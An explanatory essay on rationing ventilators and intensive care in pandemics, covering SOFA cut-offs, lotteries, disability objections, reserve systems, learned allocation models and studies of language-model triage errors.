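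Mencap, a charity for people with learning disabilities, said it was "deeply troubled," as Pavilion Health Today's *COVID-19* reported. On March 25, NICE told doctors not to use the scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism, and to assess them individually instead. The correction took five days and was possible because the flowchart was public. If doctors had privately treated needing help as a sign of frailty, Mencap would have had no published rule to challenge.

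British doctors also wanted more guidance than they got. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report*, they worried about how they would choose between patients if intensive care capacity ran out. In March 2026 the inquiry recommended a UK-wide framework of ethical and operational principles, developed with the public. The recommendation, as published by the charity Patient Safety Learning, also calls for clear triggers based partly on a measure of strain on intensive care. Under this framework, officials would fix in advance when rationing may begin, and doctors would apply the principles to individual patients.

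### Why equal chances might be fair

The philosopher John Taurek made the best-known argument against counting lives in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined six people who will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Taurek said he would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance. In his view, each of the six stands to lose one life, their own, and nobody suffers the loss of five.

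Ventilator triage usually compares chances of survival instead, such as Patient B's 80% and Patient A's 67%, but Taurek's reasoning still applies. Always choosing the patient with the better chance saves more people than tossing a coin, yet A has as much to lose as B. Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that if each life matters equally, more lives matter more. Most philosophers who have written about the problem agree with Parfit that the number of people saved matters.

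In *Fairness* (1990), John Broome argues for lotteries by separating what would do the most good from what each person has a claim to. If two people have equal claims to one ventilator, fairness would give them half each, which is impossible. A lottery comes closest by giving each an equal chance. Broome accepts that the good to be done can outweigh fairness, so his argument allows a hospital to use a score when the difference in survival is large, but it counts more heavily against a score when the difference is small. New York's rule is partly consistent with this, since it uses a lottery within the red tier.

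If claims differ in strength, the same reasoning suggests a weighted lottery. If the weights followed the chances of survival, Patient B would win 54% of the time. The lottery would save about 74 people in 100 choices, compared with 73 for the coin toss and 80 for always choosing B, so this weighting recovers very little of what the coin toss loses.

### The disability-rights argument

Disability advocates have objected to how scores measure illness and to how planners use them. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which SOFA uses to assess the brain, awards up to 5 of its 15 points for speech. An alert patient who has never been able to speak gets 1 of those 5, for a total of 11, and SOFA then adds 2 points for brain failure. Under New York's guideline, those 2 points would move someone who otherwise scores 7 from red to yellow. Oregon Health Authority's *Public Input Summary* records that many people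 raised this problem during consultations in 2024, and that Oregon then told hospitals not to use the coma scale routinely in assessing survival.

A better measure would answer that objection, but a disabled person may really have a lower chance of surviving, sometimes because of years of worse medical care. Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments*, report that disability advocates believe rationing by survival alone inherently discriminates against some disabled patients. One of them, Ari Ne'eman, preferred random selection to a detailed triage protocol. Complaints about discrimination led several states to change their plans.

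Defenders of scores reply that, before anyone falls ill, a rule that saves more people gives everyone a better chance of survival. That is true for people who know nothing about their own risk, but someone with severe lung disease may already know that the rule will give them low priority. They have little reason to accept it for the sake of better average odds.

Leaving the decision to doctors might not help disabled patients either. In a survey of 714 US physicians that Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues published in 2021, 82% thought that people with significant disabilities had a worse quality of life than other people. ASPR TRACIE forbids triage teams to consider quality of life, but a doctor's view of it could still affect an estimate of survival. It could not affect the draw in a lottery, though it could affect the decision about who may enter.

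### What a lottery gives up

A lottery does not use predictions of survival, so it is unaffected when a change in the disease makes those predictions wrong. But it also forgoes the additional lives that a valid score could have saved. Suppose 200 patients each need a ventilator and the hospital has only 100. Half of the patients have low SOFA scores, and anyone who goes without a ventilator dies. The hospital can give the ventilators to the patients with low scores or draw lots among everyone.

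| Conditions | Low scorers who survive on a ventilator | High scorers who survive on a ventilator | Saved by using the score | Saved by lottery, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score ranks patients well | 70% | 40% | 70 | 55 |
| Score is uninformative | 55% | 55% | 55 | 55 |
| Score ranks patients backward | 50% | 60% | 50 | 55 |
| Ranks well, but disease is deadlier | 50% | 20% | 50 | 35 |

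When the disease becomes deadlier for everyone, the lottery also saves fewer people, and the score still saves 15 more than the lottery does. The lottery saves more only when the score ranks patients backward. In this example, it saves 5 more lives in that case and 15 fewer when the score works. If those were the only two possibilities, the lottery would save more on average only if the chance of a backward ranking were above three quarters.

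Even a weak score saves more lives than a lottery if patients with lower scores are still more likely to survive, so evidence that SOFA has become a weak predictor doesn't by itself show that a lottery would save more. But as the score's advantage shrinks, fewer lives are lost by giving patients equal chances, and Broome's argument gets stronger. The example also assumes that everyone needs a ventilator for the same length of time. If low scorers with badly damaged lungs need one for weeks, each ventilator serves fewer people and the score loses some of its advantage.

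### First come, first served

Hospitals could also treat patients in order of arrival, as they largely do in normal times. This requires no prediction, and nobody loses a ventilator to a newcomer. If people fell ill and reached the hospital in random order, this method would work much like a lottery.

First come, first served does not give every patient an equal chance. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, point out that it may penalize people who lack transportation or accurate information about the pandemic, or who distrust the health system. Someone with a car and a regular doctor is likely to arrive sooner. Vergano and colleagues objected that once intensive care is full, the rule means refusing everyone who falls ill later, whatever their prognosis.

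Oregon has moved toward a lottery that tries to correct for unequal access. Its January 2022 rules ranked patients by their likelihood of leaving the hospital alive, according to OPB's *Oregon announces long-awaited crisis care standards for hospitals as COVID-19 numbers rise* (2022). In a tie, a patient already receiving care kept it unless their condition had worsened, and hospitals chose at random between similar patients who arrived together. The 2024 guidance calls for an individual assessment of survival and breaks ties with a weighted lottery that takes account of how deprived a patient's neighborhood is. Commenters on the draft asked the Oregon Health Authority how hospitals would get the data during an emergency and what would happen to patients with no home address. Some also worried that the guidance lacked a triage tool.

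### Reserving some ventilators

Pathak and colleagues, who are economists, think much of the conflict comes from using a single ranking for every ventilator. New York's Task Force feared that if health workers went first, they might take every ventilator in some communities, so it gave them no priority. Minnesota's planners dropped the idea of giving them priority for a similar reason. In a reserve system, the hospital divides the ventilators into categories, sets the size of each, and ranks patients separately within each category. It could allocate most ventilators by chance of survival and a few by a lottery open to everyone, so that nobody would be certain to be refused.

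Many patients qualify under more than one category, and the order in which the hospital fills the categories can then change the result. Suppose there are ten ventilators, eight open to everyone and two reserved for health workers, with patients ranked by chance of survival in both categories. The health workers who need a ventilator rank 3rd, 7th, 12th and 15th.

| Filled first | Reserved ventilators go to | Open ventilators go to | Health workers treated |
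|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 3rd and 7th | 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 6th, 8th, 9th and 10th | 2 |
| Open | 12th and 15th | 1st to 8th | 4 |

If the hospital fills the reserved category first, the same ten patients get ventilators as if there were no reserve. If it fills the open category first, two more health workers get ventilators instead of the patients ranked 9th and 10th. Pathak and colleagues propose three basic requirements: every recipient must be eligible, no ventilator may go unused while an eligible patient needs one, and nobody may get one ahead of an untreated patient who ranks higher in the same category. Both orders meet all three requirements, so planners who announce only the size of the reserve have left part of the decision open.

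A reserve also limits the harm from bad predictions. If a hospital allocates 80 ventilators by score and 20 by lottery, a score that ranks patients backward affects only the 80. But when the score works, the other 20 save fewer people than they would if they were also allocated by score. Someone still has to choose how many ventilators to reserve, because the theory of reserve systems doesn't determine the right number.

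### The critical care society's 2026 guideline

The Society of Critical Care Medicine, a US-based professional body, tried to settle some of these questions with evidence instead of expert opinion. For its *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026), a panel of 21 members, including doctors, nurses, ethicists and representatives of patients and families, reviewed the research. The panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against using a formal triage tool when hospitals are short of intensive-care beds, or to say whether doctors' judgement is better than admitting patients first come, first served. Its one positive recommendation was to involve palliative care early for patients at high risk of dying, and the evidence for that was of very low certainty.

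*SCCM Guidelines for Allocation of Critical Care Resources*, a summary in the trade press, explains why the panel found so little evidence. No study had directly compared judgement with order of arrival, partly because hospitals usually mix the two. Studies of triage tools had mostly measured how well the tools predicted death, rather than what happened to patients when hospitals used them to decide who got a bed. The panel did not assess lotteries in the same way.

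ASPR TRACIE's advice against SOFA is compatible with this, because its contributors had evidence that the score predicts poorly, while the panel was looking for evidence about how many patients live or die when hospitals use a tool. A hospital that drops its score on that advice is therefore relying on its doctors to do better than the score, but nobody has shown that they do in a real shortage.

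## The case for replacing the fixed score with a learned model

A committee of experts agreed on SOFA's points, and nobody adjusted them when COVID-19 patients began to arrive. Yet hospitals were recording each patient's measurements and whether the patient lived, which is the data needed to adjust them. Some researchers therefore want to keep a formula but have a computer derive it from recent patients' data.

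A learned model of this kind is built from past cases, like most of the formulas Meehl reviewed, so his findings apply to it more directly than to SOFA. It can also give some organs more weight than others, and its designers can test it on patients whose records they didn't use to build it. But it needs records of people with the disease, which don't exist when a new disease appears. Someone also has to specify what counts as a good result.

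### A decision tree for ventilators

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) wanted a rule that staff could follow under stress and the public could debate. They chose decision trees, which use a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the SOFA score is at least 11, to reach an action.

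They modeled each patient's stay as a Markov decision process, a sequence of states in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The state includes the patient's SOFA score, whether it has risen or fallen since the last check, and, in some versions, age and other illnesses. On arrival, the action is to give or refuse a ventilator. After 48 and 120 hours, as in the New York guideline, the action is to continue or withdraw the ventilator.

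Each outcome has a penalty, and the computer looks for trees with a low average penalty. For a patient who keeps the ventilator, the penalty is 1 for survival and 100 for death, and both figures rise by 10% for each further period of use. If the hospital refuses or withdraws the ventilator, the penalty is a third lower for death (about 67) and 50% higher for survival. The lower penalty for death represents the ventilator's value to someone else, because the model follows one patient at a time and doesn't count the ventilators. The researchers picked these numbers themselves, though they report that a wide range of others gave the same trees.

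The calculation starts with the last decision and works backward. The expected cost of state *s* at check *t* is

*V*ₜ(*s*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*ₜ₊₁(*s*′)

Here *a* is the action, *c* is its immediate cost, and *P* is the probability of moving to each possible next state *s*′. The researchers estimated *P* from hospital records. Once the computer has a tree for the check at 120 hours, it can calculate the later costs and search for the best tree at 48 hours, and then for the one on arrival.

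A decision tree must treat all patients on the same branch alike. If some of them need the ventilator and others would die even with it, the best action for the branch depends on which kind of patient is more common. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that the best tree can depend on the starting mix of patients. So if the mix changes, a tree can become out of date even if each kind of patient survives as often as before.

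The records came from 807 COVID-19 patients whom three hospitals in the Bronx put on ventilators between March 1 and May 27, 2020. Of these, 543 died. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so the data show how every patient did with one, but not what happens to a patient who loses one early. In the main results, the researchers assumed that 99% of patients who might have lived with a ventilator would die without one. The simplest tree excludes patients who score 11 or more on arrival, or 10 or more at a later check. The team then simulated the same spring with 180 ventilators, although the hospitals had used as many as 253 at once.

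| Method | Average deaths | Deaths above the actual 543 |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York guideline | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Tree using SOFA only | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Best policy without the tree restriction | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The decision tree saved about nine more patients than the New York guideline. The rule was restricted to a tree so that people could read it, and dropping that restriction would have saved about six more. Adding age made the tree's results worse.

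The comparison probably overstates the tree's advantage, since the simulation drew its patients from the same 807 records used to build the tree. The simulated New York guideline also refused a ventilator to anyone with a SOFA score of 0, whereas the real one gives such patients top priority if they need a ventilator. About a quarter of the Bronx patients scored 1 or less when they went on a ventilator, so this difference could account for some of the tree's advantage.

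### An allocator that considers every bed

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and learns which earn the most reward. The data cover 11,773 intensive-care admissions of ventilated patients in one US health system between March 2020 and January 2023, with 38 measurements for each.

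The state includes the condition of the patient in every bed, who is on a ventilator, and running totals of how many Black, white, Asian and Hispanic patients have needed a ventilator and how many have received one. The action each day is a choice of which patients to ventilate, up to the number of ventilators available. In the main version, nobody loses a ventilator they still need.

The reward has three parts. The program gains 1 point for each patient who leaves alive and loses 1 for each who dies, including anyone who needs a ventilator and doesn't get one. It loses 0.1 points for each ventilator in use. It also loses points when the racial makeup of the patients who got ventilators differs from that of the patients who needed them. This fairness penalty is 1,000 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over groups of *n* × ln(*n*/*m*), where *n* is a group's share of those in need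 and *m* is its share of those treated. Suppose Black patients are 15% of those in need but 12% of those treated, with everyone else in a single second group. The divergence is about 0.004, so the penalty is about 4 points, the same as the drop in reward when two patients die instead of surviving.

With 100 beds there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of patients to ventilate, far too many to compare, so the program instead estimates each patient's contribution to future reward with and without a ventilator, taking into account the other patients in the unit. It then gives the free ventilators to the patients for whom the difference is largest.

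Li and colleagues trained the model on admissions up to July 2021 and tested it on new patients admitted from October 2021 onward. The table gives the results with 40 ventilators, about half the number the hospitals needed at the peak. Survival is a percentage of the number who would live without a shortage. The last column compares the racial group least likely to get a ventilator with the group most likely to get one, so 100% means equal rates.

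| Method | Survival | Lowest group rate ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2% | 96.9% |
| Decision tree from Grand-Clément and colleagues | 76.2% | 94.4% |
| SOFA tiers, with a lottery for ties | 80.9% | 92.4% |
| SOFA plus other illnesses and age | 82.0% | 90.7% |
| Learned allocator, no fairness term | 84.8% | 86.9% |
| Learned allocator with fairness term | 85.4% | 95.2% |

Adding the fairness term raised the share of Black patients who got a ventilator when they needed one from 72% to 80%. The share for white patients fell from 84% to 83%, and survival was no lower. This is probably the best evidence that a learned model could improve on a score, but it comes from a simulated shortage. The simulation also assumes that patients who go without a ventilator die, although the allocator still did better when the researchers assumed a lower risk of death.

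A learned model would also be hard to challenge. Mencap could read NICE's flowchart and object to it, but nobody can read a neural network that way. The public could debate the reward, including the weight of 1,000 on fairness, but not why the network ranked one patient above another. The hospital would also need a separately trained network for each possible number of ventilators, and the researchers built 85 networks.

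### When the disease changes

In Li's test, the decision tree did little better than a lottery and clearly worse than SOFA. Only 12% of Li's patients had COVID-19, whereas all the patients used to build the tree did, and Li's team used a version that included age and body mass index. Grand-Clément and colleagues had warned that the model needs retraining for each new disease or patient population. A rule fitted closely to one disease may perform worse on a different mix of patients than a crude score not fitted to any particular disease.

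Retraining takes time, and a model trained on the full Bronx records would have been ready only after New York's first wave had peaked, because the records end in late May 2020. Early data would also be misleading, because deaths come sooner than recoveries. Half of the Bronx patients who died did so within 12.5 days of admission, but half of the survivors stayed for more than 29 days. Completed cases from the first few weeks would therefore have been mostly deaths, and a model trained on them could have underestimated patients' chances of survival.

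Li and colleagues offer some evidence on the other side. When they trained the allocator on only the first three months of the pandemic, survival in the test was 83.7%, still better than with SOFA. But since most of the patients they studied did not have COVID-19, this doesn't show how quickly a model could learn about a new disease.

### Language models and missed emergencies

A language model can give an answer without a new set of records. It takes a description in ordinary words, so doctors could add a sentence about what they had learned that week. So far, researchers have mostly tested such models on triage that ranks how urgently people need care, not on triage that decides who must lose a ventilator.

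In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that gives health advice, including how soon to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the service on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Three doctors had set the correct level of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the service advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

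All 64 responses concerned two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, the service listed the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign and then discounted it. In a separate set of 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, the service missed none. The 52% error rate therefore shows a serious weakness with illnesses that are still getting worse, but it isn't an estimate for emergencies in general.

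The format of the test may also have mattered, since the service had to choose one of four lettered answers. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, used their own asthma case to test other models with and without that requirement. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 trials when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Gemini models showed a similar difference, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. But when the team used the original study's prompts, removing the constraints helped some models and hurt others. The team couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which was not available in Australia.

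Newer models still make this kind of error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems and found too little urgency in 8% of high-risk responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1.

### The cost ratio behind a referral

A model can miss an emergency because it underestimates the danger, or because its probability threshold for sending patients to the hospital is too high. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They took 576 of the cases from Ramaswamy's team, 64 of them emergencies, and asked models for the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In a separate conversation, they asked whether the patient should go to the hospital.

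The models were similarly good at ranking the cases, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99, but their decisions differed. ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. The other model families caught 94 to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12 to 28%. Yamin's team concluded that much of the difference came from the threshold each system used.

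The threshold follows from the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability of an emergency, *M* the cost of missing one and *F* the cost of an unnecessary visit. Sending the patient has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not sending the patient has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Sending is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

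If a missed emergency is 10 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10), or 1 in 11. The table applies the formula to a patient with a 12% chance of an emergency.

| Missed emergency compared with unnecessary visit | Threshold | Patient at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as bad | 1 in 11 (9%) | Send |
| 5 times as bad | 1 in 6 (17%) | Don't send |
| Equally bad | 1 in 2 (50%) | Don't send |
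| One-tenth as bad | 10 in 11 (91%) | Don't send |

Yamin's team then stated in the prompt how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary visit. When the ratio was 5 or 10, GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more emergencies with no increase in unnecessary visits. Other models also shifted in the intended direction, but the Claude models shifted less than they should have, and the smaller GPT and DeepSeek models hardly shifted with reasoning switched off.

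The threshold doesn't fully explain the missed emergencies, because even at the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's probabilities implied it could. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the service, because the version in the original test is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or settings. The 64 emergencies are the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases as before, a narrow basis for an AUROC. On a broader set of 1,248 cases that counted borderline ones as emergencies, the AUROCs for models on their high reasoning setting were somewhat lower, at 0.88 to 0.94.

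Most of the models were also poorly calibrated, so a stated probability of 9% might not mean a 9% risk. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose its threshold by testing the model on local cases that its own doctors have reviewed. The hospital would have to repeat the test if the link between the model's estimates and real outcomes changed. Such an outcome shift would undermine the old threshold just as it would New York's cut-off of 11.

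### Changing the model can change the rule

When the prompt gave no cost ratio, each model still behaved as if it had one. Yamin's team estimated these ratios by comparing each model's decisions with its own probabilities. The ratios reflected moderate to strong caution about missing emergencies and varied between models and between reasoning settings of the same model. The team argues that clinicians could not easily have predicted them.

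A hospital could therefore change its triage policy without meaning to. Suppose it replaces a model that acts on a ratio of 10 to 1 with one that acts on 5 to 1, and both give the same patient a 12% chance of an emergency. The old model would send the patient to the emergency department and the new one wouldn't, even though no one at the hospital had decided to accept more missed emergencies. A lower reasoning setting could have the same effect. By contrast, someone has to edit a public document to move New York's cut-off from 11 to 10.

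Stating the ratio would remove much of this problem if the model followed it. Officials could also change the ratio as a shortage got worse or eased, which fixed SOFA cut-offs don't allow. They would then have to say publicly how bad they think each error is, which they may not want to do.

### Using new information

A patient's condition can also change within an hour, and a language model may not take proper account of what it learns later in a conversation, even though learned models are supposed to adapt. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested six models on conversations between triage nurses and patients. The models had to assign one of five urgency levels at several points in each conversation. The researchers measured agreement with the correct level using weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for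 perfect agreement, and penalizes large errors more than small ones.

With complete written records, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They did worse with the conversations, and additional turns did not help. Removing the first four turns, in which the patient explains the main complaint, changed the models' answers throughout, while removing later turns made almost no difference. The models could identify warning signs in the later turns when asked. But the probability they gave the correct triage level fell as the conversation went on, in the four models where the researchers could measure it.

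In a further test on 50 conversations, models and clinicians could choose when to commit to an answer. Three clinicians mostly waited for more information and scored 0.89 to 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30. Other models had written these conversations, so the scores may not carry over to real patients. The anchoring also appeared in another 50 conversations that clinicians wrote, and letting the models reason at length before answering mostly didn't help. Ventilator time trials depend on revising the first judgement, so a model that held on to its first impression would be badly suited to deciding on day five whether a patient had improved.

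### Willingness to delegate

Military researchers have focused on the values behind triage decisions. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's (DARPA) In the Moment program aims to build battlefield triage algorithms that decide as a trusted person would. Turek (2024) explains in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* that the program scores how closely an algorithm matches a person on attributes such as tolerance of risk and respect for rules. It defines trust as the person's willingness to hand over difficult decisions.

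Other work shows how such matching might operate with language models. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage scenarios, often with no right answer, in which each choice reflects a high or low level of some attribute. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) used these scenarios to test models instructed to favor particular values. In one scenario, a car has hit a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without instructions, the model chose to treat the thief first. When instructed to consider what people morally deserve, it chose the other person. Four models made the intended choice 66% to 75% of the time on average with such instructions, compared with about 50% without them. The score measures how often a model's choices match the assigned value, so a model could reach 100% while misjudging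 who would survive.

The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials using DARPA's methods at two military sites in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026), the researchers first recorded how each participant set priorities in simulated mass-casualty scenarios, such as whether to treat an attacker or a victim first. Participants then reviewed decisions by a simulated lead medic, which an AI had matched or deliberately mismatched to their own priorities, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterward that the medic was an AI. The account gives no results.

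Dstl suggests that more confidence in delegating could save lives by speeding up triage. This could happen if the delegated decisions are at least as good as the ones they replace, but the trials were not designed to test that. The scenarios had no correct answers, so the researchers could not count errors. Participants who were willing to delegate to an apparent human may also be less willing to delegate to a known AI. People may delegate most readily to someone who shares their mistakes. A medic who relies on SOFA might willingly delegate to a model that ranks patients by SOFA. If a new virus had made the score misleading, both would pick the same wrong patients.

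## Does a score chosen beforehand still predict who will die?

Hospitals kept records on the patients they treated in the last two pandemics, so researchers can check whether SOFA scores were misleading. They calculate the score each patient would have had when a triage team would have needed it, then compare the scores with who died.

### The cut-off at 11

Ontario's protocol excluded patients with scores above 11 because Christian expected more than 90% of them to die. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment in H1N1 pandemic planning* (2011) checked that figure against 10,204 patients admitted to three intensive-care units between 2003 and 2008. Of those who first scored above 11, 59% died. The death rate passed 90% only for scores above 20, which 0.2% of patients had. Among patients with H1N1 influenza who scored above 11 during the 2009 pandemic, 31% died.

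The planners' 90% figure was wrong from the start, as Wunsch's US data also suggest, so the pandemic does not explain the fall from 90% to 59%. Only the fall from 59% to 31% could be an outcome shift, and it is uncertain because so few H1N1 patients had such high scores. The 95% confidence interval for the 31% figure runs from 5% to 56%.

The 90% figure probably comes from results for 352 patients at a Belgian intensive-care unit, where 20 of the 21 patients with scores above 11 died. *The Simple Triage Scoring System (STSS) successfully predicts mortality* (Adeniji and Cusack, 2011) reproduces these results, and MDCalc's death rates match them to the decimal point. The jump in deaths that makes 11 look like a sensible cut-off therefore depends on only 21 patients, so the true death rate above that score could have been below 80%.

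Adeniji and Cusack studied 62 adults with H1N1 at a hospital in Southampton, England. Three died, too few to estimate an AUROC. Ontario's criteria would have kept five of the 62 out of intensive care, one because of the score and four because of other illnesses, and all five survived.

### COVID-19 patients on ventilators

Doctors suspected early in 2020 that SOFA would be a poor fit for COVID-19. *Toward a COVID-19 Score-Risk Assessments and Registry* (2020) pointed out that only one of its six parts measures lung function, while many COVID-19 patients never developed multiple organ failure.

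Robert Raschke and colleagues tested the SOFA score on 675 adults at 18 intensive-care units in the southwestern United States, as Healio's *SOFA score ‘inadequate’ for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) reported. All of the patients went on ventilators between March and August 2020, after at least four hours on oxygen. Raschke's team scored them on their worst readings from the 48 hours before the breathing tube went in, because that is when a triage team would have to choose. About 60% of the patients died or went to hospice care. SOFA's AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.66 for age alone.

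*Performance of Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines* (Jezmir, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) tested state triage rules as well as the SOFA score alone. The study included 2,272 COVID-19 patients from 68 US hospitals, all intubated on their first day in intensive care, and measured deaths in the hospital within 28 days. New York's tiers had an AUROC of 0.61, and the ungrouped SOFA score had 0.64. A version of Colorado's rule, which adds points for other illnesses, had the highest AUROC, at 0.67.

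The team also simulated giving one ventilator to the highest-priority patient in groups of two or five, leaving out groups in which everyone lived or everyone died. With five candidates, New York's tiers produced a single winner only 6% of the time, and a lottery settled the rest. The ventilator went to someone who had survived in 61% of the groups of five, but lotteries had picked nearly all of those survivors. Under Colorado's rule, 42% of the groups of five needed a lottery, and the ventilator went to a survivor in 70%. When the researchers broke New York's ties by age group before using a lottery, the share of ventilators that went to survivors rose to 71%.

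*Preintubation Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality* (Keller, Wang and colleagues, 2022) covered far more patients, 15,122 from 86 US health systems. SOFA scores from before intubation predicted death in the hospital with an AUROC of 0.66. Grouping the scores into categories lowered this to 0.54. Age alone predicted death better, with an AUROC of 0.71. Of the 36 states that had ventilator rules, 31 used SOFA.

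### When age became the better predictor

None of these results shows that COVID-19 was the problem, because SOFA might have done just as badly on earlier patients. Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*. Their COVID-19 patients were 2,648 adults admitted to five hospitals in the Yale New Haven system between March and August 2020, and their earlier patients were 75,601 people in US intensive-care units in 2014 and 2015. For both groups, the researchers took the highest SOFA score from the first 24 hours and counted deaths in the hospital.

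| Patients | AUROC, SOFA | AUROC, age |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 2014–15 | 0.735 | 0.628 |
| All COVID-19 admissions, 2020 | 0.679 | 0.795 |
| COVID-19 patients in intensive care, 2020 | 0.562 | 0.698 |

A planner who compared the two predictors on the older records would have had good reason to choose SOFA, but it would have been the wrong choice for COVID-19. This reversal is the clearest evidence of a shift, because a score that never worked would have done badly in both periods.

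The comparison has weaknesses. The earlier patients were all in intensive care, while three quarters of the COVID-19 patients never were. The last row of the table addresses this difference, but it covers only 642 patients, and the confidence intervals for age and SOFA overlap slightly. The COVID-19 patients also came from one health system and the earlier ones from many. Still, Raschke's and Keller's teams also found that age predicted death better than SOFA in other hospitals.

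### SOFA plus age

*Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) examined life support in general, because a hospital in a surge may run short of intensive care as a whole. It covered 7,660 patients and 16,711 episodes of life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals between March 2020 and March 2022. An episode began when a patient started drugs for shock, breathing support or high levels of oxygen, and ended after more than eight hours without any of them. The researchers sampled the patients so that 90% had COVID-19, as in a severe surge. They scored each organ at its worst in the 48 hours before the episode, and the outcome was death in intensive care or transfer to hospice.

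Using 12 hospitals in the Chicago area, they built a score that combines SOFA with age:

combined score = 0.26 × (age − 18) + SOFA

In the Chicago data, each year of age raised the log odds of death by 0.031 and each SOFA point raised them by 0.12. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.26, so ten years of age count as much as 2.6 SOFA points. Suppose Patient A is 30 and has a SOFA score of 9, while Patient B is 75 and has a score of 4. Patient A's combined score is 0.26 × (30 − 18) + 9, or 12.1, and Patient B's is 0.26 × (75 − 18) + 4, or 18.8. Patient A's lower combined score would put A first, although New York's tiers favor Patient B. With these SOFA scores, Patient A would go first whenever A was more than about 19 years younger than B.

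Hermsen's team then tested the scores at ten hospitals in and around St. Louis. The AUROC was 0.54 for SOFA, 0.51 for New York's tiers, and 0.62 for SOFA plus age. The tiers were almost useless for ranking patients, and even the combined score was weak. The next table compares the death rates predicted from SOFA alone with the actual rates.

| Age | St. Louis: mean SOFA | St. Louis: predicted deaths | St. Louis: observed deaths | Chicago: predicted deaths | Chicago: observed deaths |
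|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 6.25 | 13% | 5% | 22% | 12% |
| 40–50 | 6.26 | 13% | 8% | 23% | 14% |
| 50–60 | 6.02 | 14% | 10% | 23% | 18% |
| 60–70 | 5.99 | 14% | 12% | 23% | 22% |
| 70–80 | 5.68 | 14% | 19% | 24% | 30% |
| Over 80 | 5.30 | 14% | 31% | 24% | 37% |

The researchers had adjusted the SOFA model to the average death rate in St. Louis, so its predictions were right on average, but they were badly wrong within age groups, much like the invented score that gives everyone a 50% chance. A triage rule based on these predictions would underestimate young patients' chances of survival and overestimate old patients'. Adding age to the model brought its predictions close to the observed rates for nearly every age group. It also narrowed, but did not close, most of the gaps between racial groups.

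In St. Louis, the youngest patients had some of the highest SOFA scores and the lowest death rate. According to the supplement to *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, each additional SOFA point was associated with 6% lower odds of death there, but 13% higher odds in Chicago. The adjusted model for St. Louis therefore assigned a slightly higher risk of death to patients with low scores. If the AUROC of 0.54 reflects that reversed ranking, as seems likely, a triage officer who prioritized patients with low scores would have achieved an AUROC of about 0.46, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from drawing lots.

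St. Louis had more repeated episodes per patient, but they don't explain the odd result. When the team counted only the first episode of each hospital stay, SOFA's AUROC was 0.55. More St. Louis patients had the maximum points for the brain, and Hermsen and colleagues suspect that the result comes from differences in patients and record-keeping. Two groups of hospitals treating the same disease in the same two years could thus get opposite results from the same score.

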